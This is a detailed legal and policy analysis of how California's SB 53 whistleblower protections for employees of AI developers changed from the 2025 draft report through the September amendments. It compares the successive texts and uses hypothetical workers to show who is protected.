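The report is a little more definite about dangerous conduct that breaks no law. Bommasani and colleagues noted that many existing protections cover only violations of law, so employees may have no violation to report if their company releases a model without following its own safety policy, even though this may clearly create a risk. They wrote that policymakers "may consider protections that cover a broader range of activities", perhaps borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from fields such as cybersecurity. They did not say how serious a danger would have to be for an employee who reported it to be protected.

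The California Report on Frontier AI Policy mentions company boards and designated government bodies as possible recipients of whistleblower reports, and it calls for a clear and secure reporting process. A clear process would help whistleblowers and help companies protect their trade secrets. The report does not designate a California agency to receive reports.

In a footnote, the report sets aside enforcement and non-disclosure agreements, although it calls both "essential considerations". It therefore gives legislators no advice on confidentiality agreements, even though it cites a letter complaining about them.

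### From draft to final report

The report's list of changes since March includes references to protecting whistleblowers who are not employees. Other requests had less effect. Bullock and Arnold (2025) made three suggestions in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* on 8 April. Both work with LawAI but wrote in a personal capacity.

Their first concern was that the draft seemed to limit protection to risky conduct that also violated company policy. Such a rule would discourage companies from adopting strict safety policies, since a company with no policy could never violate one. They proposed using the language of the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The final report does not include that language. It still mentions a breach of company policy, though this reads more naturally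 as an example than as a condition for protection. Legislators put a close variant of the federal phrase into SB 53 in September.

Bullock and Arnold also pointed out that the draft did not mention section 1102.5, which would make a new AI statute largely redundant unless it covered something else, such as serious dangers that were legal. The whistleblower section of the final report still omits section 1102.5 and says only that public employees generally have stronger protection than private ones. This omission is serious because the report was advising California legislators, who needed to know what their law already covered.

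Their third suggestion was a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures, with procedures for acting on them. They argued that without these, the state might have no clear chain of command for handling a warning. The final report asks for a clear process but does not propose an office.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* criticised the Working Group for staying close to existing American and Californian law. It objected that the group had recommended protecting only a few kinds of people and had not asked for a right to warn the public of imminent threats, a stronger burden of proof on employers, or deadlines for handling reports. SB 53's spring text already went further than the Working Group's report on the burden of proof and, with its monthly updates, on deadlines.

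### Which came first

According to LegiScan, Wiener added the whistleblower clause to SB 53 on 27 February 2025, 19 days before the draft report appeared. The clause already covered contractors who did risk-related work, and it let employees use the internal channel in good faith. It also covered reports of dangers that involved no violation of law, and Bullock and Arnold, commenting on the draft report, cited SB 53 to the Working Group as an example of a bill that protected such reports.

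The report and the bill more likely overlap because they had a common source than because Wiener had heard informally what the group was considering. He might have heard, since his January text had mentioned the group's findings as a possible basis for the bill. But the final text of SB 1047 had contained the same three elements in August 2024, before the group existed. The report cites the "right to warn" letter, which had probably also influenced the Assembly's version of SB 1047.

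### SB 53 becomes a transparency bill

Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53 on 8 July. A week earlier, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his press release of 9 July, credits the new transparency provisions to the Working Group and says the bill "retains" its whistleblower protections.

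The amendments followed the report in several ways:

- **Safety protocols.** A large developer would have to write, implement and publish a protocol explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks and reduces them. The report had asked for more openness about safety practices.
- **Transparency reports.** With each new model, the developer would publish the results of its risk assessments. It would also have to disclose any limits it had placed on outside evaluators' freedom to talk to the public or the government. The report had raised the same concern about evaluators.
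- **Incident reports.** The developer would have 15 days to tell the Attorney General about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Members of the public could also report incidents. The report had recommended this mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting.
- **Adjustable thresholds.** The Attorney General could update the definition of a large developer as the technology changed.

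Under the second provision, a company could still ask an evaluator to keep quiet about some matters, but it would have to say so publicly.

Wiener followed the report's advice on thresholds less closely. He replaced the $100 million computing-cost test with a count of computing operations, defining a large developer as one that had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against using computing power alone. On 17 July, the Assembly added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, to spare start-ups. The report had also cautioned against the usual measures of company size, because a small company can build a very powerful model.

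The whistleblower clause used the same definition of a large developer, so each change that spared smaller companies from publishing protocols also removed their staff's protection. The case for exempting smaller companies is much weaker here, since a ban on retaliation places very little burden on a start-up unless it wants to punish a whistleblower.

### The word "contract"

The March text of SB 53 banned rules that silence whistleblowers but did not mention contracts. The Senate fixed this weakness before the summer. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the successive versions, shows that the next version added the words "entering into" and "contract". LegiScan dates this version to 23 May 2025, and the Senate adopted it when its Appropriations Committee released the bill.

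The Working Group is an unlikely source for this change. Its final report was still more than three weeks away, and even that version deliberately avoided discussing non-disclosure agreements. The sponsors' coalition is a more plausible influence, because it had complained about such agreements in a letter that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted in April. However, the bill's history does not show who asked for the wording.

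The ban now covered an agreement negotiated with a single researcher as well as company-wide policies. Because the clause used the words "entering into", a developer could violate it by signing such an agreement, even without trying to enforce it. This matters because much of the pressure in OpenAI's exit agreements came from terms the company said it had never used.

By July, the bill also forbade contracts that prevented an employee from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5. That section's own ban on preventing disclosures mentions only rules, regulations and policies.

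The clause still did not fully cover exit agreements. Like SB 1047's clause, it did not mention former employees. It defined an employee, in the present tense, as someone who "performs services" for an employer. It also did not affect promises not to criticise the company in public.

### The clause in July and August

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved SB 53 on 16 July with no votes against. The committee's analysis reprints the bill with the amendments that appeared in the 17 July version, which remained current until the end of August.

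The clause protected corporate officers and ordinary employees in any job. Contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers qualified if they were "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing catastrophic risk". The text now listed independent contractors, freelancers, people supplied by a labour contractor, and board members, which made it easier for workers such as freelance red-teamers to see that they could be covered. The new wording also removed the terms left over from SB 1047 and the odd definition of a contractor.

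Another provision covered firms that supplied services related to catastrophic risk, such as testing companies. A developer could not use a contract to stop such a firm or its employees from reporting to the Attorney General, federal authorities or the developer itself. The provision banned only such contract terms, so a developer could apparently stop hiring a testing company because of its report. The bill also did not restore SB 1047's ban on retaliation by contractors against their own staff.

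Employees could report a developer if they had reasonable cause to believe either that its activities posed a catastrophic risk or that it had violated the bill's transparency rules. "Catastrophic risk" replaced "critical risk" on 8 July. Under the new definition, the developer's work had only to "materially contribute" to the harm, whereas the old one required it to "result in" the harm. This made reporting easier, because a model that helps someone build a weapon is never the only cause of an attack. On 17 July, the Assembly also lowered the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

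Suppose the engineer with the pathogen warning expects about 70 people to die if someone misuses her company's model. The spring text would not have protected her, but the version of 17 July would. Her evidence would also fit well with the new definition, which now included a model's ability to give "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon.

The transparency rules gave her more to report because the company now had to publish its testing procedures and follow them, so skipping a promised test could break the law. Section 1102.5 would also have protected her if she reported that breach to the state, but a contractor would have had to rely on the new clause.

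Under the clause, employees could report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, anyone with authority over them, or colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The Senate had added supervisors on 23 May, so an engineer could first tell her manager, as most people would, even if the manager had no authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The 17 July version also let the Attorney General pass an employee's report to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or another state agency. The public could not obtain the report through a records request. From 2027, he would publish an annual summary that combined employee reports and named neither the employees nor the companies. These rules protected whistleblowers better than SB 1047, which would have let officials publish individual complaints, but the public would not learn from the summary which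 company's model was dangerous.

The clause kept the spring text's provisions on injunctions, attorney's fees and burden of proof. The transparency rules now carried fines of up to $1 million for a first knowing violation that endangered life, and up to $10 million for later ones. These fines did not apply to retaliation, because the rules were in the Business and Professions Code and the whistleblower clause was in the Labor Code. The RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the New York governor's decision, set a penalty of $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower provisions.

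The main sentence of the clause was also flawed. Read strictly, it forbade a developer to adopt a rule or contract that "retaliates against an employee", but did not forbid retaliation by other means. A judge would very probably have read it as banning both, since the section on the burden of proof refers to prohibited actions against an employee.

### The report's influence on the clause

The table compares the clause before the draft report with the final report and the July text.

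| Subject | SB 53, 27 February | Final report, 17 June | SB 53, 17 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Covered for risk-related work | Benefits and costs discussed | Covered for risk-related work, with freelancers named |
| Dangers that break no law | Covered if they met the definition of critical risk | An option to consider | Covered, with a lower casualty threshold |
| Good faith | Enough for the internal channel | Suggested as a possible model | Enough for the internal channel |
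| Silencing agreements | Rules and policies | Set aside | Rules, policies and contracts |
| Enforcement | Injunctions and attorney's fees | Set aside | Injunctions and attorney's fees |

Wiener did not widen the use of the good-faith standard, which would probably have been the clearest sign that the report had reshaped the clause. An employee still needed reasonable cause to be safe from retaliation. The main addition traceable to the report came indirectly, through the transparency rules it inspired, which gave employees new violations to report.

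Supporters described a closer connection between the report and SB 53. The sponsors' coalition told the Assembly that the report "recommends strengthening whistleblower protections" and that SB 53 mirrored this recommendation. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill took the report's recommendations into account. Both quoted the passage on what policymakers "may consider", but that wording is a weaker endorsement than either suggested.

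The report probably helped the clause more by giving it political support. The July bill's reasons for legislating included, almost word for word, the report's statement that whistleblower protections are a key instrument of transparency. In a press release, the Governor of California (2025) presented the report as a framework that could help policymakers provide guardrails for frontier AI. Newsom had vetoed one bill with a whistleblower clause, and Wiener could now tell him that his own experts supported whistleblower protections.

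### The trade associations' objections

CalChamber, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, TechNet and the Insights Association opposed the July bill unless legislators amended it. Their letter included a section on whistleblowers, unlike the objections to SB 1047 that legislative staff had quoted a year earlier.

The coalition's first complaint was that employees might abuse the clause and damage a developer's trade secrets, intellectual property or reputation. It wanted further safeguards but had not yet settled on any. It said limiting protection to corporate officers and people involved with critical risk would help, but would still include anyone who worked on trust and safety or tested models.

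This misdescribed the July text, which limited only contractors and advisers in that way and protected ordinary employees whatever their job. The complaint about testers is also hard to accept, because they are the people most likely to discover a dangerous capability, and a law that protected only the most senior risk assessors would exclude many people with first-hand evidence. The concern about trade secrets is stronger, but the permitted recipients were government authorities and people within the company, and the bill exempted employees' reports from public records requests.

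The coalition's second complaint was that applying the word "employee" to contractors risked misclassification, meaning that a contractor might later use the definition to claim an employee's other rights. Disputes like Bennett's with his water district gave companies some reason to worry, although SB 53 applied its definition only to the whistleblower chapter.

The largest business coalition on record against the July bill suggested that the bill protect a "covered person" and define that term to include both employees and contractors. This would have kept contractors in the clause, but legislators removed them less than two months later.

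The coalition also wanted the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk to apply only if the developer had made them intentionally, or at least recklessly. This would have affected whistleblowers less directly. An employee who could show that a published safety claim was wrong would also have needed some reason to think that the company had meant to mislead people or had ignored the truth.

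Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. It argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators", especially for abstract dangers such as a model evading human control. The objection has some merit, because experts disagree about how likely such events are. But the vagueness could also hurt employees, who would have to persuade a judge that their fear was reasonable. The group's letter was partly out of date, because in it the group objected to the $100 million computing-cost threshold that Wiener had just removed.

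The Silicon Valley Leadership Group also opposed the bill. No leading AI developer took a side under its own name. Transformer reported that companies were lobbying mostly in private and complaining about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

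### The end of August

The 17 July version required large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030, to implement the report's advice on outside assessment. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 29 August with amendments that removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The new text, which appeared on 2 September, still protected contractors and, according to CalMatters' record, kept the same permitted recipients and the same two kinds of reportable problem.

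Without audits, the state would depend more on insiders to learn whether a company was following its published protocol. Transformer concluded that catching a violation would depend "almost entirely on someone inside choosing to speak up". The Attorney General could sue over a violation of the transparency rules, which he could not have done under the spring text, but he still had no clear power to act on a report of a danger that broke no law.

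The Assembly's floor analysis of the 2 September text gives some idea of who would have handled these reports. The state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, expected to need eight new staff for its work under the bill: attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. It also planned to pay outside consultants, who might have been able to assess a pathogen test. According to the analysis, the bill was unclear about who would enforce the ban on retaliation.

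## How the September 2025 amendments narrowed the clause

On 5 September 2025, eight days before the California Legislature passed SB 53, the Assembly rewrote the bill's whistleblower clause. The earlier text would have let any employee of a large AI developer, and many of its contractors, report a catastrophic risk. The new text limited such reports to employees responsible for certain safety work and left contractors out. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025) lists no later amendments, so this is the wording that Newsom signed on 29 September.

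### The two texts side by side

The Assembly settled most of the summer text on 17 July and kept the clause's main rules when it amended the bill on 2 September. The table compares that text with the 5 September version, which the Legislature enacted.

| Subject | Summer text | 5 September text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that may not retaliate | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue above $100 million (from 2 September, $500 million) | All developers above 10^26 operations |
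| Who may report a danger that breaks no law | All employees and corporate officers; contractors, unpaid advisers and board members in risk-related work | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What danger they may report | A catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk |
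| Breaches of the act | Included | Included |
| Contracts that silence outside testing firms | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Who must run an anonymous internal channel | The same companies that may not retaliate | Only those with revenue above $500 million |

Some features of the final clause predate the September amendments. "Catastrophic risk" replaced "critical risk" on 8 July, employees could already report breaches of the act under that version, and the casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50 on 17 July. The Assembly's floor analysis of the 5 September text could mislead readers because its summary of the clause still mentions "critical risk" and employees in general, in the same words as the analysis of the 2 September text. Staff probably copied the paragraph without updating it. Further down, the analysis correctly lists the removal of contractors.

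### Covered employees

The law defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The three verbs come from SB 1047, which used them to extend the clause to outside experts. The summer text of SB 53 used them to limit only which contractors, advisers and board members qualified. In September, legislators extended that limit to the whole workforce.

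The amendments also replaced "involved with" with "responsible for". Suppose a programmer who normally works on the company's app spends two weeks helping the safety team run a test. She is involved with assessing risk, but her employer could say that only the team's leader is responsible for it. LawAI considers the scope of the term ambiguous. The act requires judges to interpret it liberally, which would help the programmer. The company's lawyers would reply that legislators chose to replace a broader phrase.

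A critical safety incident, for the purposes of the whistleblower clause, is one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

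Legislators had also narrowed this list, which in July covered any theft of weights and any such deception by a model. But an employee qualifies if she is responsible for the risk of an incident, even if she never witnesses one. Someone who tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon is plainly assessing the risk of the second kind of incident.

Security staff probably qualify as well. The separate definition for companies' own reports to the state counts a theft of weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The whistleblower clause also counts property loss, and stolen weights could be worth billions of dollars to the company.

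As under SB 1047, the company can tell employees about their rights with either a workplace notice or an annual written one. If it chooses the written notice, it must decide who is covered. An employee who receives the notice can later use it as evidence that the company regarded her as covered. Other employees have to guess whether they are covered, and could lose their jobs if they guess wrong.

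### Contractors and testing firms

The summer text named independent contractors, freelancers and agency workers. The final clause doesn't mention them, or unpaid advisers or board members, and it leaves "employee" undefined. A contractor could still argue that the company has misclassified her, as Shawn Bennett did against his water district, but the deleted words are good evidence that legislators meant to exclude genuine contractors.

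Legislators also deleted the summer text's ban on contracts that stop testing firms and their staff from warning the authorities.

The September amendments also dropped the July committee text's requirement that developers publish any limits they placed on an evaluator's freedom to speak to the public or to officials. The final act requires large developers to provide only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer can therefore require a testing firm to stay silent without disclosing that requirement. This is a more serious loss than the removal of freelancers alone, because the Assembly had already dropped mandatory audits, and voluntary outside testing was the nearest substitute.

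### What the danger must be

The summer text protected an employee who reasonably believed that her company's activities "pose a catastrophic risk". Under the September amendments, she must reasonably believe that those activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that this danger results from a catastrophic risk.

The new wording closely follows the federal standard that Bullock and Arnold had recommended to the governor's experts in April. They had proposed it to define which lawful dangers were serious enough, but legislators added it on top of the casualty and damage thresholds, so an employee has to satisfy both.

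The extra words change little for the engineer with the pathogen warning. She can name the pathogen, the model and the test, and a disease that might kill hundreds of people is a danger to public health on any reading. An employee with a general fear that the next model will be hard to control is in a weaker position, because the company can argue that his warning is not specific.

The phrase may also weaken the protection for reports of financial harm. If a model could steal $2 billion from bank accounts without human help, that would meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, but the company could argue that stolen money is not a danger to health or safety. A judge might reject that argument because it would leave the billion-dollar threshold with little effect in the whistleblower clause, but an employee deciding whether to speak up could not count on that.

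Legislators also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, which matters more. In July, the definition covered a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final text covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A tester who finds that a model will guide criminals through shutting down a city's hospitals could no longer rely on this part of the definition, because the criminals would be supervising the attack. The part on weapons still includes a model that helps people, so the change does not affect the pathogen case.

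The harm must also arise from a single incident. The 8 July text included a "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have covered a model stealing small amounts from many victims over several months.

### The exclusions

The September text excludes several kinds of risk from the definition.

The first exclusion covers information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" somewhere other than a foundation model. SB 1047 had a comparable exception, but Wiener left it out of the first version of SB 53. Now that it is back, a company in the pathogen case can again argue that the same steps are in a textbook, though the engineer still needs only reasonable cause to believe that the model adds to the danger.

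The exclusion of "lawful activity of the federal government" is harder for an employee to get around. If she believes a lawful military use of her company's model could kill bystanders, she cannot report it as a catastrophic risk under the clause. The San Francisco Public Press noted that the Defense Department had announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July, so the exclusion could affect several of the companies the act was written for. The exclusion does not stop an employee from reporting that the company has broken the act, or that the government's activity is unlawful.

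Legislators also excluded harm involving a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. This exclusion barely narrows the definition, which already requires a material contribution.

Finally, a fall in the value of shares or other equity does not count as property damage. Without this rule, an embarrassing incident that cut a company's market value by $2 billion might have qualified as a catastrophe. The whistleblower chapter uses the words "damage to, or loss of, property" only to define catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents, so the rule does not limit what an employee can recover if the company cancels her equity in retaliation for a report. The Public Press instead read the rule as preventing a whistleblower from suing over a fall in the company's share price.

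### Where a report can safely go

The amendments also created two traps for employees who choose the wrong recipient.

In the summer text, the Attorney General received both employees' warnings and companies' reports of critical safety incidents. Legislators moved the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, which must also accept reports from the public. The whistleblower clause does not list that office as a recipient, so a covered employee who warns it about a danger that breaks no law lacks the protection they would have had by writing to the Attorney General. Section 1102.5 would protect a report to either office if it concerned a breach of the act.

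The change may also have kept employees' warnings from the people best able to assess them. The Office of Emergency Services will receive the companies' confidential summaries of risks from models they use internally, so it has more reason than the Attorney General to hire technical staff. The Attorney General may forward an employee's report to other agencies, but must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

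The amendments also narrowed protection for warnings made inside the company. A covered employee may still tell a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but in September legislators added a requirement that this colleague also be a covered employee. A company lawyer or compliance officer who handles complaints may have no responsibility for safety incidents, so a warning to that person might not be protected, even though the company could well ask the same person to run its anonymous channel.

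### What employees gained

A few of the changes helped employees. The 2 September text of the clause did not protect staff of a developer with $400 million in revenue, however powerful its models were. On 5 September, legislators extended the ban on retaliation to every frontier developer, meaning one that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The requirement for an anonymous internal channel is the only part of the clause that still depends on a developer's revenue.

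Legislators limited most of the act to frontier models, but the whistleblower chapter still refers to foundation models, which can be smaller. Wiener told the Assembly's privacy committee on 11 September that the whistleblower protections "do apply to smaller models as well", according to CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). They do so only at companies that have also trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

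Another addition protects people whom the new definition excludes. The summer text already said that the clause did not limit section 1102.5, and the final text adds that this includes the right of employees "who are not covered employees" to report violations of the act. They would probably have had this right anyway, but a company can no longer argue that legislators took it away by creating a special category.

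Legislators also made it clearer that breaking a safety promise can be a violation. The July text required a large developer to "write, implement" and publish its safety protocol. The final act calls the document a frontier AI framework and adds the words "comply with". A large developer that ignores its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

This gain is limited because the framework itself can now be vaguer. The July version required a developer to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail", while the final act requires it to describe how it "approaches" a list of subjects. If a company promises only to involve outsiders where appropriate, rather than to have them review every model, its employees have no clear rule to check. The act also now excuses false statements about risk if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

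### Three workers under both texts

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model that will coach a beginner through making a pathogen. Hundreds of people could die if someone used it. Three people know about the test result:

- a safety evaluator on the company's staff, who ran the test;
- an engineer who maintains the company's billing system and read the result in an internal discussion;
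- a freelance tester, who repeated the test under a three-month contract.

In the first version of the story, the company breaks no law. It has followed its framework, which allows it to keep developing the model, and it has said nothing false. In the second version, the company promised in its framework that outside biologists would review the model before release, but it skips the review. Each worker reports what they know to the Attorney General, and the company then dismisses them or ends their contract.

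| Worker | What they report | Summer text | 5 September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Lawful danger | Protected | Protected |
| Safety evaluator | Breach of the act | Protected | Protected |
| Billing engineer | Lawful danger | Protected | Not protected |
| Billing engineer | Breach of the act | Protected | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| Freelance tester | Lawful danger | Protected | Not protected |
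| Freelance tester | Breach of the act | Protected | Not protected |

**The evaluator** is protected under both versions, because assessing this kind of risk is her job and she can describe a specific danger to public health. Her case is somewhat harder than it would have been in August, since the company can now dispute whether the danger is specific enough and whether the same instructions are already public. If she reports the skipped review, she avoids those arguments, because she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke its framework.

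The amendments remove the billing engineer's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, even though he knows exactly what the evaluator knows. LawAI and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* both describe the result as two tiers, in which all employees can report violations of SB 53 but only some can report catastrophic risks that break no law.

The engineer therefore has a strong reason to look for a violation. He could compare the company's public statements with the test result and report them if they seemed misleading. This is a reasonable use of the law, but it encourages employees to turn a warning about a pathogen into a complaint about public statements. His other option is to ask the evaluator to make the report, which works unless she disagrees with him about the danger or is too afraid to speak.

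If an employee whom the new clause doesn't cover reports a breach, section 1102.5 gives him much of the same protection, including the same burden of proof. But he has no right to use the company's anonymous channel, and the company has no duty to explain the rights in the new clause to him.

**The freelance tester** loses protection for both reports. The summer text covered them because she did risk-related work. She has no claim under the new clause, and section 1102.5 does not cover genuine contractors. Unless she persuades a court that she was really an employee, the company can end her contract even if she has proof that it broke the law.

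If she were employed by a testing firm, Section 1102.5 might stop the firm from dismissing her for reporting the skipped review. But it would not stop the developer from taking its business elsewhere, and the firm's managers would know that when they decided how to treat her.

Excluding the freelance tester is the least defensible result of the amendments, because the company hired the tester to find technical dangers. Legislators could have worried that people far from safety work would misjudge those dangers, which might justify treating the billing engineer differently.

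### Does the law protect only reports made after harm?

In December 2025, the San Francisco Public Press published Jason Winshell's investigation of the amendments. Its most serious claim was that employees are protected only if the problem they report has already caused injury or death, or if they predict that a rogue AI will cause a catastrophe. A comparison in the article described employees' position before harm occurs as "Not protected".

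The whistleblower chapter lets covered employees report either a violation of the act or a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. It does not support Winshell's claim that they could report only the four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm. The chapter uses the term "critical safety incident" only in its definitions, where it helps determine who is a covered employee.

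Neither ground for a report requires anyone to have been hurt. A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" of future deaths, injuries or damage, and a developer's activities can "pose" a danger long before an accident. The evaluator could report the pathogen test while the model was still in development. A company can also violate the act without causing harm, by skipping a promised review or publishing a false statement.

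The definition also includes a model that gives a person expert-level help with a weapon, so the danger does not have to come from a rogue AI.

Winshell asked Wiener this question at an event on 10 November. Wiener replied, "I think it would be before or after", and added that before was obviously better. He was right on this point, though Winshell took the answer as a sign that the senator did not know his own bill.

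Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns on surveillance and transparency, made a better objection in the same article. She said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a particular risk would cause enough damage. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe this, not proof, but an employee still has to judge the scale of the harm. Someone who finds a flaw that could kill people, but doesn't know whether it would kill five or five hundred, cannot be confident that the clause protects her.

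The Public Press was also right that the amendments left most of the workforce without protection for reporting dangers that break no law. It described those excluded as "low- and mid-level staff", but coverage depends on role rather than seniority, so a newly hired evaluator qualifies and a vice-president of sales does not. The article also gave too little weight to section 1102.5, which still protects all employees who report a breach of the law.

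Winshell's comparison with other industries is more convincing. Wiener had called it "a very bold new step" to protect reports of unsafe practices that may not break the law. Winshell found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, and a California law for health care, already protected such reports. These laws also protected contractors. SB 53 may have been new for AI, but it covered fewer people than these older laws, which legislators could have used as models.

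### What the trade associations wanted

In the clearest official explanation of the amendments, staff of the Assembly's privacy committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They listed the removal of contractors among the changes.

Several of the September amendments match requests that CalChamber and other trade associations made in a July letter. The associations had objected to counting contractors as employees, and legislators removed the contractors. Legislators also deleted the words "assist in a cyberattack", which the associations said could apply to ordinary software. The associations had asked for a definition that excluded "publicly available data" and "nonmaterial contribution", and the September text included both exclusions.

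The July letter wrongly described the clause as already limited to officers and people in risk-related work. In September, legislators made that description roughly true for employees by limiting the clause to "covered employees". The new term resembles the associations' "covered person", but leaves out the contractors whom that term would have included.

These close matches make it likely that the letter, or the same arguments made in private, influenced the wording, though legislators could have reached some of these limits independently.

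CalChamber, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet still objected after the amendments. They wrote again after 5 September with a broader objection, saying that SB 53 "rewrites California's already robust whistleblower protections for just one industry". They argued that a special standard would set a poor precedent and cause confusion, and that existing law already covered AI safety.

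The same letter weakens that last claim. The associations explained that existing protections are deliberately tied to illegal conduct so that everyone knows what is covered. If so, those protections do not cover an AI danger that breaks no law, which is the gap the clause was meant to fill.

The laws they cited as examples do not fill the gap either. A Labor Code section on unsafe working conditions would not protect an employee worried about people outside the workplace. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which they cited as protecting reports of substantial dangers to public health, is a federal law that protects employees of public companies who report fraud.

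The associations had a stronger argument about uncertainty, since employers need to know which reports the law protects. They wrote that researchers often disagree about what is risky, and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective to settle such disagreements. But legislators had added that phrase to make the standard stricter, and without it employees would have had one fewer test to meet.

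### Encode, Anthropic and the governor's office

Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the compromise. Sunny Gandhi, its vice-president of political affairs, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He said protecting too many people might lead more of them to use the law unfairly. Encode had tried to balance public safety against the companies' concerns about trade secrets and whistleblowers dragging them "in public or in private".

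Concern about trade secrets helps explain why legislators narrowed the clause, but it is less convincing as a justification, because the clause never protected anyone who went to the press. Covering more people might have brought the Attorney General more weak complaints, but his staff could have set those aside. Protecting trade secrets would have been a better reason for stricter rules on handling reports than for limiting who could make them.

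Adam Billen, Encode's vice-president of public policy, told the committee on 11 September that the last round of amendments came from negotiations with "the Governor's admin and stakeholders". Wiener also said he had worked intensively with stakeholders "including the administration". Newsom's office therefore had a part in the final bill, but neither Billen nor Wiener said whether it had asked for changes to the whistleblower clause. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so Wiener had good reason to accept whatever the office considered necessary.

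Anthropic supported the bill and, in a letter quoted in the Assembly's floor analysis, praised its "clear whistleblower protections" for reports of violations and of substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. The letter's description follows the September wording, so the company was endorsing the narrower clause. A spokesman for Wiener told the Public Press that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance" on the bill. He did not say what it concerned, and there is no evidence that Anthropic asked for the limits on who could report.

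Other large developers stayed out of the public debate. At the hearing, Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked why they had taken no position. Wiener answered that he could not speak for them.

### What the public record leaves out

Nobody has publicly identified who wrote the definition of a covered employee or who first asked for it, and the Legislature does not publish that information. When the Public Press asked Wiener about the late amendments shortly after the bill passed, he said he could not recall the details of the end-of-session rush. The newspaper then asked by email which organisations and people had taken part, and a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

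Winshell also requested the legislative records. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that organisations had sent to committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. The committee cited an exemption that allows, but does not require, the Legislature to withhold such records. Wiener's staff confirmed that he had talked to TechNet before the vote. Winshell also cited a Politico report that Wiener had written to several AI companies that summer to ask for suggestions.

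The available evidence therefore supports the conclusion that legislators narrowed the clause to reduce industry opposition. It does not show which company or association obtained which change, or what Newsom's office wanted.

David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who later advised California legislators, predicted something like this at the September 2024 US Senate hearing where Saunders also testified. He said that lobbyists could take a well-intentioned bill "at the 11th hour" and make it meaningless. His prediction only partly fits SB 53. The changes came very late, but the evaluator in the pathogen case can still report a lawful danger, which section 1102.5 had never allowed.

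### The last votes

The Assembly had changed so much of SB 53 on the floor that its rules required the bill to return to the privacy committee, which met on 11 September. Each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each. Wiener listed the main amendments but did not mention that contractors and most employees had lost protection for reporting dangers that broke no law. He told Dixon that "someone who's working at a AI lab" should be able to speak up about a danger without fearing retribution. The summer text fit that description better than the amended one.

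The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also praised the whistleblower protections and quoted the new phrase about a specific and substantial danger. CalChamber's representative referred members to the associations' letter "in the interest of time", and the other opponents were just as brief. Nobody at the hearing discussed the removal of contractors. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

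Supporters also had little time to react. A Senate floor analysis lists nearly 50 organisations in favour as of 9 September, four days after the amendments. Two of them, Oakland Privacy and the whistleblower support nonprofit The Signals Network, later told the Public Press that they were unhappy with the narrower clause. The committee's staff had warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

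The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records 59 votes in favour, including Dixon's. The Senate's analysis gives the vote as 45 to 7 but notes that the roll call was not yet available, so this was probably an early count.

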